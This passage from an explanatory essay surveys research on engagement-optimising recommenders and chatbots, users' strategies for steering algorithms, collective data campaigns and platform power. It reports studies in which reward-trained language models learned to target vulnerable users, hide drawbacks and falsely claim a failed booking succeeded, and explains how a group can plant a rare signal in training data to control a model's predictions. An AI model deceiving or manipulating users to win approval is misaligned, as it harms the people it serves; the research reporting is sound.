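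A crude policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at tampering even though other policies did about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that forbidding tampering would have reduced the operator's reward only slightly. Because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulated users, the simulation doesn't measure how strong such an effect is in people.

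In 2024, Williams and Carroll trained language models that learned to target the vulnerable 2% of simulated users. These models mostly worked over a much shorter horizon. The main experiments started with a small chat model that had ordinary safety training. A second model simulated the user in conversations of one or two exchanges and rated the replies. Williams and Carroll repeatedly retrained the chat model to produce more replies like those that scored well. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of retraining.

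One of their settings closely resembles the two evenings of video. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it. Williams and Carroll concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In their other settings, the model mostly won approval by taking advantage of users, without needing to change what they wanted. It encouraged people who already wanted to take drugs, and told a customer that a failed booking had gone through.

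The model identified vulnerable users from background details that came with each conversation, such as signs that someone depended heavily on the chatbot. It also learned to target them without being told they were gullible. Safeguards sometimes made things worse. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking customers out of their trips. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce harm but improved scores on standard safety tests.

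Williams and Carroll also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would give gradual influence more time to work. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly. Their results also depend on the simulated users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users can have quirks that training exploits, such as agreeing with a model's mistakes. But Williams and Carroll cite some support from real people. In a concurrent study by other researchers, training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers.

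### What happens with real people

Developers have since trained chatbots on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict which of Meta AI's replies would get a "Love" reaction. Its predictions served as one of three rewards for training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Real user feedback can favour harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, where it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A system trained only on such ratings would have an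 incentive to produce more of these conversations. The analysis can't show that a system would learn to do so, and it mostly measures the risk of distortion, because researchers seldom see what users went on to believe or do.

There is better evidence that chatbots can change what people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran trials with 3,534 people, adjusting a language model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship. In the main trial, people talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew faster with the relationship-seeking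 versions. Those versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Using the model brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

These people increasingly wanted something they enjoyed less. An optimiser scored on return visits would score higher as a result, and one trained on users' first impressions would become warmer than they would later like.

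Preferences can shift much faster. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or another participant. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with ChatGPT. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Some of the shift in the five-minute experiments may be ordinary learning, since people found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected. The original self might well accept a change that came about through learning.

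Political opinions are easy to change in an open argument. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in such experiments have agreed to discuss the topic. A chatbot designed to persuade users covertly has to wait for a chance to bring it up.

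In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect of covert persuasion by a chatbot. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

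| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the small shift on the broader attitude scale just reached significance. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Low exposure only partly explains the result, because the estimated effect among people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities heard the arguments more than twice as often but were no more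 persuaded. Passing mentions, with a median of 54 words on the subject, seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

The experiment tests how well the chatbot persuades under a fixed and deliberately restrained instruction. The chatbot wasn't rewarded for success, so it couldn't learn which users or arguments to target. The average effect also doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they expect even smaller effects in a heated election.

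Users in the covert group were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. They didn't measurably reduce their use during the eight weeks. If they did so later, an optimiser rewarded for engagement would have an incentive to avoid this kind of persuasion, unless the opinions it instilled made people use the platform more.

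## How one user can steer the algorithm

In the A/B game, the optimiser could ignore the user's threat to leave if it showed her A. The threat is more believable if she uses the same algorithm repeatedly and it adapts to her habits. She can then settle on a pattern of behaviour and let the algorithm respond, which makes her the leader of a Stackelberg game and the optimiser the follower.

### Why the slower side leads

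*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* argues that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can write whatever gets past it, so the filter leads and they follow. But if the filter's owner retrains it every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because this week's emails shape the filter applied to them. Spammers then do best to send emails that make the retrained filter lenient. The paper proves, under some technical conditions, that if one side adapts much faster than the other and both learn sensibly, they end up on average where they would if the slower side led.

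A platform with plenty of computing power can choose its own speed, and so whether to lead or follow. It may prefer to follow. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from one feature of its applicants, which they can all inflate by up to 2 units. In the paper's formulas, we set the feature's true effect and its natural variance both to 1.

| | Applicants inflate by | Average gain in their scores | Lender's avoidable prediction loss |
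|---|---|---|---|
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the applicants lead, they inflate the feature less because they know the lender would respond to more inflation by giving it less weight. Both sides do better as a result. But this lender only wants accurate predictions, whereas a platform that earns money from the time users spend on it has more to lose by letting them lead.

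Many feeds adapt within a single session, faster than most people change their habits. By this reasoning, the user of such a feed is already the leader. A naive user leads without knowing it, and the algorithm learns from her habits to show her A.

### Refusing the tempting item

Shirali works out what a user can achieve by leading on purpose. At each step, the algorithm offers an item and the user's deliberate side accepts or refuses it. Once she accepts, her impulsive side decides how long she stays, so she can't show that she dislikes A by watching only five minutes of it.

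In the A/B game, A keeps the user on the platform for 30 minutes and is worth 3 to her, while B keeps her for 10 minutes and is worth 4. Suppose she always accepts B but accepts A only with probability f. Offering A then earns the algorithm 30f minutes on average, and offering B earns it 10. The algorithm therefore does better by offering B when f is below one third. If she refused A only one time in ten, offering A would still earn 27 minutes, so the algorithm would keep offering it and she would lose the enjoyment of the offers she refused.

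This assumes that the algorithm has already identified what kind of user she is. At the start of a session it hasn't, so it has to choose an opening offer that suits its whole mix of users. Suppose the others really prefer A, stay as long as she does for each item, and accept both. The algorithm gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before.

If the algorithm opens with A and she refuses, it loses 10 minutes on that step. It also learns her type, because users who prefer A never refuse it, and offers her B from then on. If it opens with B, everyone accepts and it learns nothing. It then keeps offering B to users who would have stayed for A, and loses 20 minutes on each of them at every step, or 200 in all after weighting. The algorithm therefore opens with A unless users like her outnumber the others by more than 20 to 1, so her type can be "too rare" to change the default even if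 it makes up 95% of the audience.

She then has to decide whether refusing A is worth it. If she always accepts, she gets 3 at every step. If she refuses, she gets 0 at the first step and 4 at every later one. Suppose she gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. Accepting is then worth 3/(1 − γ) to her in total, and refusing is worth 4γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better if γ is above 3/4. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which Shirali calls her effective horizon. Refusing therefore pays only if

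effective horizon > 4/(4 − 3) = 4 steps.

In general, the threshold is the value of B divided by the difference between the values of B and A. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. Refusing A only some of the time doesn't shorten it, because her payoff always lies between the payoffs from always refusing and never refusing.

The threshold is higher when A is nearly as good as B. If A were worth 3.9 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 40 steps, because she would recover her loss from the first step at a rate of only 0.1 per later step. A user is therefore least likely to correct the algorithm when each mistake harms her only slightly, even though small losses can add up to a large one over many steps.

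How hard it is to look four steps ahead depends on what counts as a step. On a music service, four steps might be four songs. Shirali also describes a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating whatever its user feels, which delays the user's progress. A user who decides once a week whether to accept that mode has to look a month ahead, when she may badly want the validation now.

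Some of the model's assumptions favour the user. She knows what each item is worth to her, and the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The leader is also strictly a whole type of user, so everyone who shares her interests follows the same strategy. If other users of her type always accepted A, the algorithm might have no reason to interpret her refusal as a preference for B.

### A button that costs something

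Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it costs the user 0.2 in effort. The algorithm sees every press. She now has a better plan for the first step. She presses the button, which reveals her type, and still accepts A just under a third of the time. The first step is then worth about 3 × 1/3 − 0.2 = 0.8 to her instead of 0, and she gets B afterwards. Shirali's formula for the required horizon becomes

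[4 − (3 × 1/3 − 0.2)]/(4 − 3) = 3.2 steps.

We can check both thresholds by adding up her payoffs without any discounting.

| Steps | Always accepts A | Refuses A, then gets B | Presses the button, then gets B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 60 | 76 | 76.8 |

Refusing breaks even at exactly four steps, and using the button breaks even between the third and fourth. Over 20 steps, a user who looks far enough ahead comes within 4 of the aligned benchmark of 80. A user who always accepts A loses 20 over the same period, and her loss keeps growing after that.

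Even if pressing the button took no effort, it would reduce the required horizon only to 3. The algorithm in this model maximises minutes, so if she pressed the button but kept accepting A, it would still show her A even though the button had revealed that she preferred B. She therefore also has to refuse A at least two times in three. The button lets her get some value from occasionally accepting A without looking like the users who prefer it.

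The button helps least with the most gripping content. If A held her for 100 minutes instead of 30, she could accept it only one time in ten, and the required horizon would be 3.9 steps. If pressing the button lost her as much as she gained from accepting A occasionally, it would be no use to her.

### When steering helps the platform

A user who steers towards B cuts the platform's payoff from 30 minutes to 10. In other games, a strategic user can make the platform better off. Cen and colleagues study this in a model where the platform first commits to an algorithm and the user then plans around it.

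Suppose a film site has ten horror films and ten comedies, and earns 1 per click. It sorts users into those who click only on horror, only on comedies, or on either. One user likes eight of the horror films and six of the comedies. If she is naive and clicks on everything she likes, the site classifies her as someone who clicks on either genre and shows her both equally, so she clicks on 70% of what she sees. If she is strategic and ignores the comedies, the site shows her almost nothing but horror, and she clicks on about 80%. She and the site both gain, because her strategy makes up for the site's lack of a category for users who like both genres but prefer horror.

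Cen and colleagues prove that if the platform and the user have identical payoffs and the algorithm stays the same, a strategic user never leaves the platform worse off than a naive one. The same holds in the film example, where the platform gains from every click and the user gains the same amount if she likes the film or loses that amount if she doesn't. The A/B game has neither of these payoff structures.

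Her strategy can mislead the platform when it considers a change. Suppose it is considering a filter against toxic content that would hide the eight horror films she likes and the four comedies she dislikes. According to its records, she never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that the filter will slightly reduce her clicks. In fact, she would change her strategy and click only on comedies. The platform would then show her mostly the six comedies she likes, and her click rate would rise from 80% to nearly 100%. Because of its wrong prediction, the platform may well drop a filter that would have benefited them both.

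More flexible models of users don't reliably solve this. Cen and colleagues prove that even a platform that can represent almost any behaviour can badly mispredict the effect of a tiny change to its algorithm, because a strategic user may respond with a completely different strategy. Adding a new user model can even reduce the platform's payoff. If the new model fits a user's current behaviour but gives her worse recommendations, she will change her behaviour, which may be worse for the platform.

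A platform might try to avoid this by tracking something that users don't think to control, such as how long they pause over a post, but users can learn to control that too. Cen and colleagues instead recommend "trustworthy" algorithms, which give users no incentive to strategise and guarantee them at least a certain payoff. They suggest that offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback would help.

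Steering can be a burden for users even when the platform wants exactly what they want. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model such a platform, which assumes that users watch what they like. It shows each new user a short trial mix, then recommends one type of content based on what she watched.

In an example based on theirs, a minority user likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of those aimed at her minority, but none of those aimed at the majority. If she watches something mainstream during the trial and happens to watch nothing aimed at her minority, the platform classifies her as a majority user. Watching the mainstream videos she likes would add 0.30 to her payoff during the trial. But it would also create a 19% risk of misclassification, which would reduce her later payoff by 1.8, an expected loss of about 0.35. She therefore does better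 to skip all mainstream videos during the trial, including those she likes.

The platform then overestimates how much minority users differ from everyone else. Among other remedies, Haupt and colleagues propose that the platform commit to ignoring mainstream viewing when it makes recommendations, so that users can watch mainstream videos without giving a false impression.

### Do people behave like this?

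*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not be strategic, because few people can or will reason about a recommender in enough depth. It also predicts that users who do try to influence the recommender will often be trying to help their favourite creators.

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023, and around 60% said they did things to influence their feed. For example, 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. Some had liked videos they didn't enjoy to see more of that type. Around 30% said they would behave differently in a private mode that the algorithm couldn't learn from, and some of them said they would watch things they now avoided for fear of clogging their feed. The respondents were online survey workers, older on average than TikTok's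 users, and the survey recorded only what they said they did.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested behaviour directly. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed results for 657. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the aim was to find out what music people like in general. Everyone did a five-minute warm-up and then another five-minute session. Before the second session, a third of the participants heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, a third heard the same about listening time, and the rest heard nothing new. The songs were always random, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed about the algorithm.

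Participants who thought likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time did. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to give the algorithm more information.

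Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain why people pressed "like" more after hearing that likes mattered. It explains less convincingly why the group told about listening time gave three fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing, since their instructions didn't mention ratings. Each participant also saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they would have had trouble guessing that the researchers were comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't.

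One result fits the strategic explanation less well. People who expected recommendations had more reason to act on the information about what the algorithm tracked, but the experiment found no clear sign that they responded to it more strongly. Some participants may have been trying to communicate clearly with the player whether or not they stood to gain. Or, as Cen and colleagues suggest, people may assume from experience that likes are the best way to shape recommendations, whatever the instructions say.

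Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely across ten attempts. The answers themselves are more informative. People described keeping several accounts, browsing privately, and "liking" a song they hated in order to get more by the same band.

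This is good evidence that many people adjust their signals to suit an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they could carry out Shirali's strategy. Pressing "like" takes almost no effort, while refusing A means giving up something enjoyable now to improve later recommendations. The songs were random, so the experiment also couldn't show whether adjusting signals improves the recommendations people get.

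### Choosing what to tell the algorithm

A user can also try to steer an algorithm through the data she gives it, for example by answering a questionnaire or uploading her purchase history. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Refusing A is more persuasive than cheap talk because the user gives something up by doing it. Cheap talk can still steer the algorithm, but only if its objective is similar enough to her interests.

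*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a user who decides what data to report to a learning system. Suppose a shopping site has to choose a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly to favour cheap products. If the site knew a shopper's true purchase history, it would choose some value w. The shopper cares more about low prices than the site does, so she would prefer w + b, where b, called the bias, measures the conflict between them. Before she reports anything, the site considers every value of w equally likely. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the setting and its own ideal. Everything except w is known to both sides.

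The site can't take an exact report at face value, because she would exaggerate. It may be able to trust a vaguer one. Suppose she reports only "low" if w is below some cutoff t, and "high" if it is above. The site responds with the middle of the range she has indicated, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". She has no reason to lie if a user exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two settings, which means that her ideal has to lie halfway between them:

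t + b = 1/4 + t/2, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

This gives a cutoff above 0 only if b is below one quarter. Aryal and colleagues prove that, with a single setting and a uniform prior like this one, no kind of report can influence the learner if the bias is one quarter or more.

If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the site chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A user whose w is 0.2 wants a setting of 0.3. She is better off with 0.15 than with 0.65, so she truthfully reports "low". A user whose w is 0.4 wants 0.5 and truthfully reports "high".

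If b is 0.3, honest reporting breaks down. Suppose the site starts with a cutoff of 0.5 and chooses 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". Every user whose w is above 0.2 then prefers the higher setting and reports "high". If the site moves the cutoff to 0.2 to allow for this, everyone above 0.05 reports "high". If it moves the cutoff to 0.05, everyone does. The site then learns nothing from the report and chooses 0.5 for everyone.

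| | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings the site chooses | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.5 |
| User's average loss | 0.041 | 0.173 |
| User's loss if the site could verify her data | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Site's average loss | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Site's loss if it could verify her data | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the user would do better if she could prove what her data were, even though the site would then choose its own ideal setting instead of hers. Her ability to lie hurts her because the site takes it into account. A bias below a quarter makes influence possible but does not guarantee it, because there is always another equilibrium in which the site ignores her reports and she has no reason to make them informative.

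A user has a better chance of influencing the system when it has several settings to choose. Aryal and colleagues prove that if the system's prior is symmetrical in every direction around its average, some report can influence the system however large the bias is. The user can report on a question where the two sides don't disagree. If she and the site differ only about price, the site can believe her when she says which colours she likes, but this doesn't get her lower prices.

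## Users acting together

In Shirali's model, a user who refuses item A can change what the algorithm offers because everyone of her type refuses it too. A user acting alone can often change her own feed but barely affects what the platform's model has learned from other people. If a million people have rated a video, one more rating moves the average by at most about a millionth of the scale. A group that agrees on what to do can have influence far out of proportion to its size.

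### Planting a signal

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general theory of groups of users who act together. Suppose a site for freelancers trains a model on 100,000 CVs to predict people's skills. A group of 1,000 freelancers agree to scatter an unusual dash through their CVs and to list web development as a skill. They want the model to learn that a CV with the dash belongs to a web developer.

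The plan works because the dash is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of other people use it, which is 99 of the remaining 99,000. An accurate model gives a CV the label that is most common among CVs like it. In the worst case for the group, none of those 99 people is a web developer, and each of them cancels out one member with an otherwise similar CV. That still leaves 901 of the 1,000. If the members are typical freelancers, adding the dash to a randomly chosen CV will therefore earn it the label at least 90.1% of the time. In general,

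success ≥ 1 − r × (1 − a)/a,

where a is the group's share of the data and r is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal.

| Group's share of the CVs | Guaranteed success if 0.1% of others use the dash | Guaranteed success if 1% of others use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0 | none |
| 0.5% | 80% | none |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% |

The group therefore needs to be large only relative to the number of other people who use its signal. The bound assumes that the model is as accurate as the data allow, and a less accurate model is harder to steer. The guarantee for a group of 1% would fall from 90% to 88% if the model's probabilities could be off by 0.1, and to about 50% if they could be off by 0.4.

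Hardt and colleagues tested the strategy on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. When members could change both the text and the listed skill, the dash reliably controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 altered CVs out of 25,000. In a harder version, only people who already had the target skill added the dash, and the strategy needed about 10% of them, or between 1% and 5% of all CVs, depending on the skill. Even then, the model reliably included the skill in its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

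A group can also teach a model to ignore a feature, such as a video's length, by supplying labels that don't depend on it. In all these cases, the group changes the model's predictions but not the platform's objective, so a feed that earns money by the minute would still favour A.

### Boosting neglected content

Some groups want to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a platform that predicts each user's tastes partly from other people's ratings. The platform can't collect every user's rating of every item, so it uses the strongest patterns in the ratings and discards the weaker ones. People with unusual tastes then get recommendations meant for the majority.

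Suppose a book site has 400 mainstream readers, 100 for each of four popular books. Each reader rates their favourite 5 and has no interest in the others. Nine more readers like only one niche book, which they also rate 5. When a group likes only one book, the strength of its pattern in the ratings (the singular value) is the rating times the square root of the group's size, which is 50 for each popular book and 15 for the niche one. If the site ignores any pattern weaker than 20, it will recommend popular books to the nine niche readers.

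Now 40 of the mainstream readers, ten from each group of fans, rate the niche book 4, although it is worth 0 to them. This raises the strength of the niche pattern to about 28, so the site no longer drops it.

| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the recommended book to each niche reader | 0 | 5 |
| Value of the recommended book to each mainstream reader | 5 | 5 |
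| Total user welfare | 2,000 | 2,045 |
| Total of all ratings given | 2,045 | 2,205 |

The members have to rate the niche book below their own favourites, or the site will start recommending it to them. There also have to be enough of them. With c members spread evenly over the four groups of fans, the theorem guarantees success here if

225 + 16c − 10c > 20².

The 225 comes from the niche readers' own ratings (9 × 5²), and the 16c comes from the members' ratings of 4. The 10c accounts for the overlap between the campaign and mainstream taste, which makes the niche pattern harder to distinguish. The guarantee requires about 30 members, but a direct calculation shows that 12 would be enough.

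Members would need to know a lot about the site and each other's tastes to work this out. Fedorova and colleagues give a procedure for choosing the rating and prove that it tolerates small errors in that knowledge. Their main theorem also assumes that the two groups of readers have no tastes in common, but they prove a similar result without that assumption.

They then simulated a campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, and it mostly recommended popular ones. They then altered the records of 80% of the readers of popular books, so that each appeared to support one or more of ten neglected authors, and retrained the model. For test users who had really chosen those authors' books, the original model recommended the books between 7% and 58% of the time, depending on the author. The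 retrained model did so at least 90% of the time, with hardly any loss of overall accuracy. These are large effects, but each author had only 10 to 26 such test users. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and they didn't test smaller groups.

People do attempt such campaigns. In 2020, TikTok users organised to support Black creators whose work they believed the platform was suppressing, and book lovers there have also organised to promote marginalised authors. Hardt and colleagues mention people who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, to avoid boosting the originals. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites Taylor Swift fans who swapped tips in 2021 on how to make her old *Fearless* album disappear when she released a new recording. In a survey of 100 users by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided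 it, to influence other people's feeds. None of this is evidence that the attempts succeed.

### When a protest pays the platform

The book campaign is a protest against the site's algorithm, but it can also benefit the site. If the site's goal is accurate recommendations, it gains for the same reason as the niche readers. If its goal is engagement, which Fedorova and colleagues measure as the sum of all ratings, it also gains, because the sum rises from 2,045 to 2,205. They conclude that a platform doesn't necessarily need to remove the incentive for such protests.

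The gain in engagement follows almost directly from how engagement is defined. The extra 160 is 40 members times a rating of 4, and the site would get it even if the campaign failed. In practice, a rating of 4 might stand for watching videos or writing comments, which take time. The model doesn't include the value of that time. If it were more than 1.125 per member, the members would lose more than the 45 that the niche readers gained.

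Users can protest by withholding engagement. When they refuse A, for example, the platform loses minutes of their time. They can also hold a "data strike", in which they stop supplying the data the model learns from, or leave together for a rival. These protests put more pressure on an engagement-seeking platform than a campaign that asks everyone to watch, like and comment more.

A platform's own campaigns can have a similar side effect. In a large field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary campaign for a social cause made a platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The recommender had learned from users' responses to the campaign and changed their feeds.

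### The platform's power over users

A group of users can try to influence a platform's algorithm, but the platform can also influence them. Its performative power is the most it could change users' behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. The measure depends on which behaviour and which changes to the algorithm we consider. It covers only the platform's ability to influence users, so a platform could have great performative power and use it entirely for their benefit.

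Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

Normally, the first ordinary result on Google got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, it got 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with shopping boxes, moving it down one place and showing advertisements and boxes above it together removed 66% of its clicks. Since Google could make much larger changes, these figures are lower limits on its power over clicks. The volunteers were people the researchers could reach personally or by email, so the exact numbers may not hold for everyone.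 *Performative Power* (2022) had earlier estimated, from other researchers' data, that moving a search advertisement from second place to first raised its clicks by about 21%.

The experiment also had a legal purpose. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate that if a rival shopping site got 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those came when it ranked in the top two results, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic with small changes to the results page.

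*Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment on X, published in 2026, which found that the feed algorithm promoted conservative content and shifted users' political opinions in that direction. The shift persisted after the algorithm was switched off.

In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place got the most clicks. If an algorithm treated clicks as a direct measure of relevance, they would therefore seem to support almost any ranking it chose. Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than its replacements did, so relevance also affected clicks.

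The platform's power can also work in a group's favour. If a campaign lifts an item one place in the ranking, people who have never heard of the campaign will click on the item more, and the model may learn from those clicks too. But *CoSimRec* (2026), which simulates coordinated accounts, finds that the effect depends on the data and the recommender. Coordination worked when it produced the kind of signal that the ranking rewarded.

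### What stands in a group's way

Groups are hard to form because people can often benefit without joining. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic argument by the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose that joining costs c, that members receive a benefit equal to the group's success rate, and that everyone else receives a fraction γ of it. A self-interested person joins only if

success > c/(1 − γ).

With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, joining is only worthwhile if the success rate exceeds 0.4. In the CV example, 167 members out of 100,000 would be enough to guarantee that. Once they have joined, everyone else has a reason to follow, but somebody has to persuade or pay the first 167. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the required success rate is 2, which is impossible, so nobody joins out of self-interest. The members of the book campaign already get their favourite books,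 so they gain nothing from its success and have to be motivated by concern for the niche readers.

Members may also run risks by altering their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) therefore develops ways for a group to estimate its effect from data it can observe before it acts.

The theorems above assume that the platform trains on whatever data it receives. In practice, the freelancing site could look for odd marks that suddenly predict a skill, and discard the CVs that contain them. It could also make its model less sensitive to rare patterns, though this would make it somewhat less accurate. A privacy safeguard might have the same effect. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies groups trying to influence a model trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.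 This also limits what a small group can do. A platform will presumably resist harder when it has more to lose, and one that wants engagement has little reason to stop people from rating more books.

If people use a platform to organise, it can also intervene while a group is still forming. In Chitiva and Hernández's model, users want to act on their own views but also to act like other people, and they learn about both the issue and each other from the posts they see. The platform can lower participation by showing the keenest users' posts to fewer people, without deleting or altering anything. The model is about political participation, but the same method would work against a campaign aimed at the platform. The method relies on users not asking why they see some posts and not others.

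Groups can also interfere with each other. Suppose a second group of 1,100 freelancers uses the same dash to signal database skills. The model will then associate the dash with databases, and the first group will have almost no success. If the groups choose different marks, both can succeed. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) analyses how the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and on how well their aims agree. *Sync or Sink* treats members who make mistakes much like a rival group, since both add data that doesn't follow the plan. In the CV example, mistakes do less damage than a rival group. If 300 of the original 1,000 members typed the wrong dash, the other 700 would still have a guaranteed success rate of about 86%.

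People outside any popular movement can use the same methods. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers music fans who promote a song by agreeing where to place it in their playlists. One person who controls many playlists could do this alone for private gain, and an already famous artist could use it to take even more attention from lesser-known ones.

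## Competition between platforms

In most of the models so far, the user's only alternative to the platform is to leave. A rival platform gives her another option, and in the A/B game that can be enough to secure the aligned benchmark. Item A is worth 3 to her and keeps her for 30 minutes, while item B is worth 4 and keeps her for 10. Suppose two identical platforms each choose how often to show A, and she joins whichever feed is worth more to her. If both always show A, they split the users and each averages 15 minutes across all users. A platform that showed A only 95% of the time would attract everybody and average 29 minutes. Its rival would then do better by showing A slightly less often still, and so on until neither platform shows A and the user gets 4.

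Competition between platforms works like price competition, with tempting content in place of a high price. It can fail the user if she doesn't know how good each feed is before she joins, doesn't choose by her considered interests, finds one platform better in other respects, or splits her time between platforms.

### Biases that cancel out

Some providers care more about what the user does next than about winning her time. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI medical assistants sponsored by drug makers.

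Suppose a doctor has to prescribe either drug X or drug Y. X is right for 60% of patients, and only the assistants can tell which patients those are. The doctor gets 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each drug's maker gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its drug.

| Right drug | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | X's maker | Y's maker | Makers' average |
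|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| X | Y | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | X | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | Y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Neither maker can be trusted alone. If X's maker had the only assistant, the assistant would reveal nothing, and the doctor would prescribe X to everyone and be right 60% of the time. But the average of the two makers' payoffs always equals the doctor's payoff plus 1, because she always prescribes one of the two drugs and so one maker gets the bonus.

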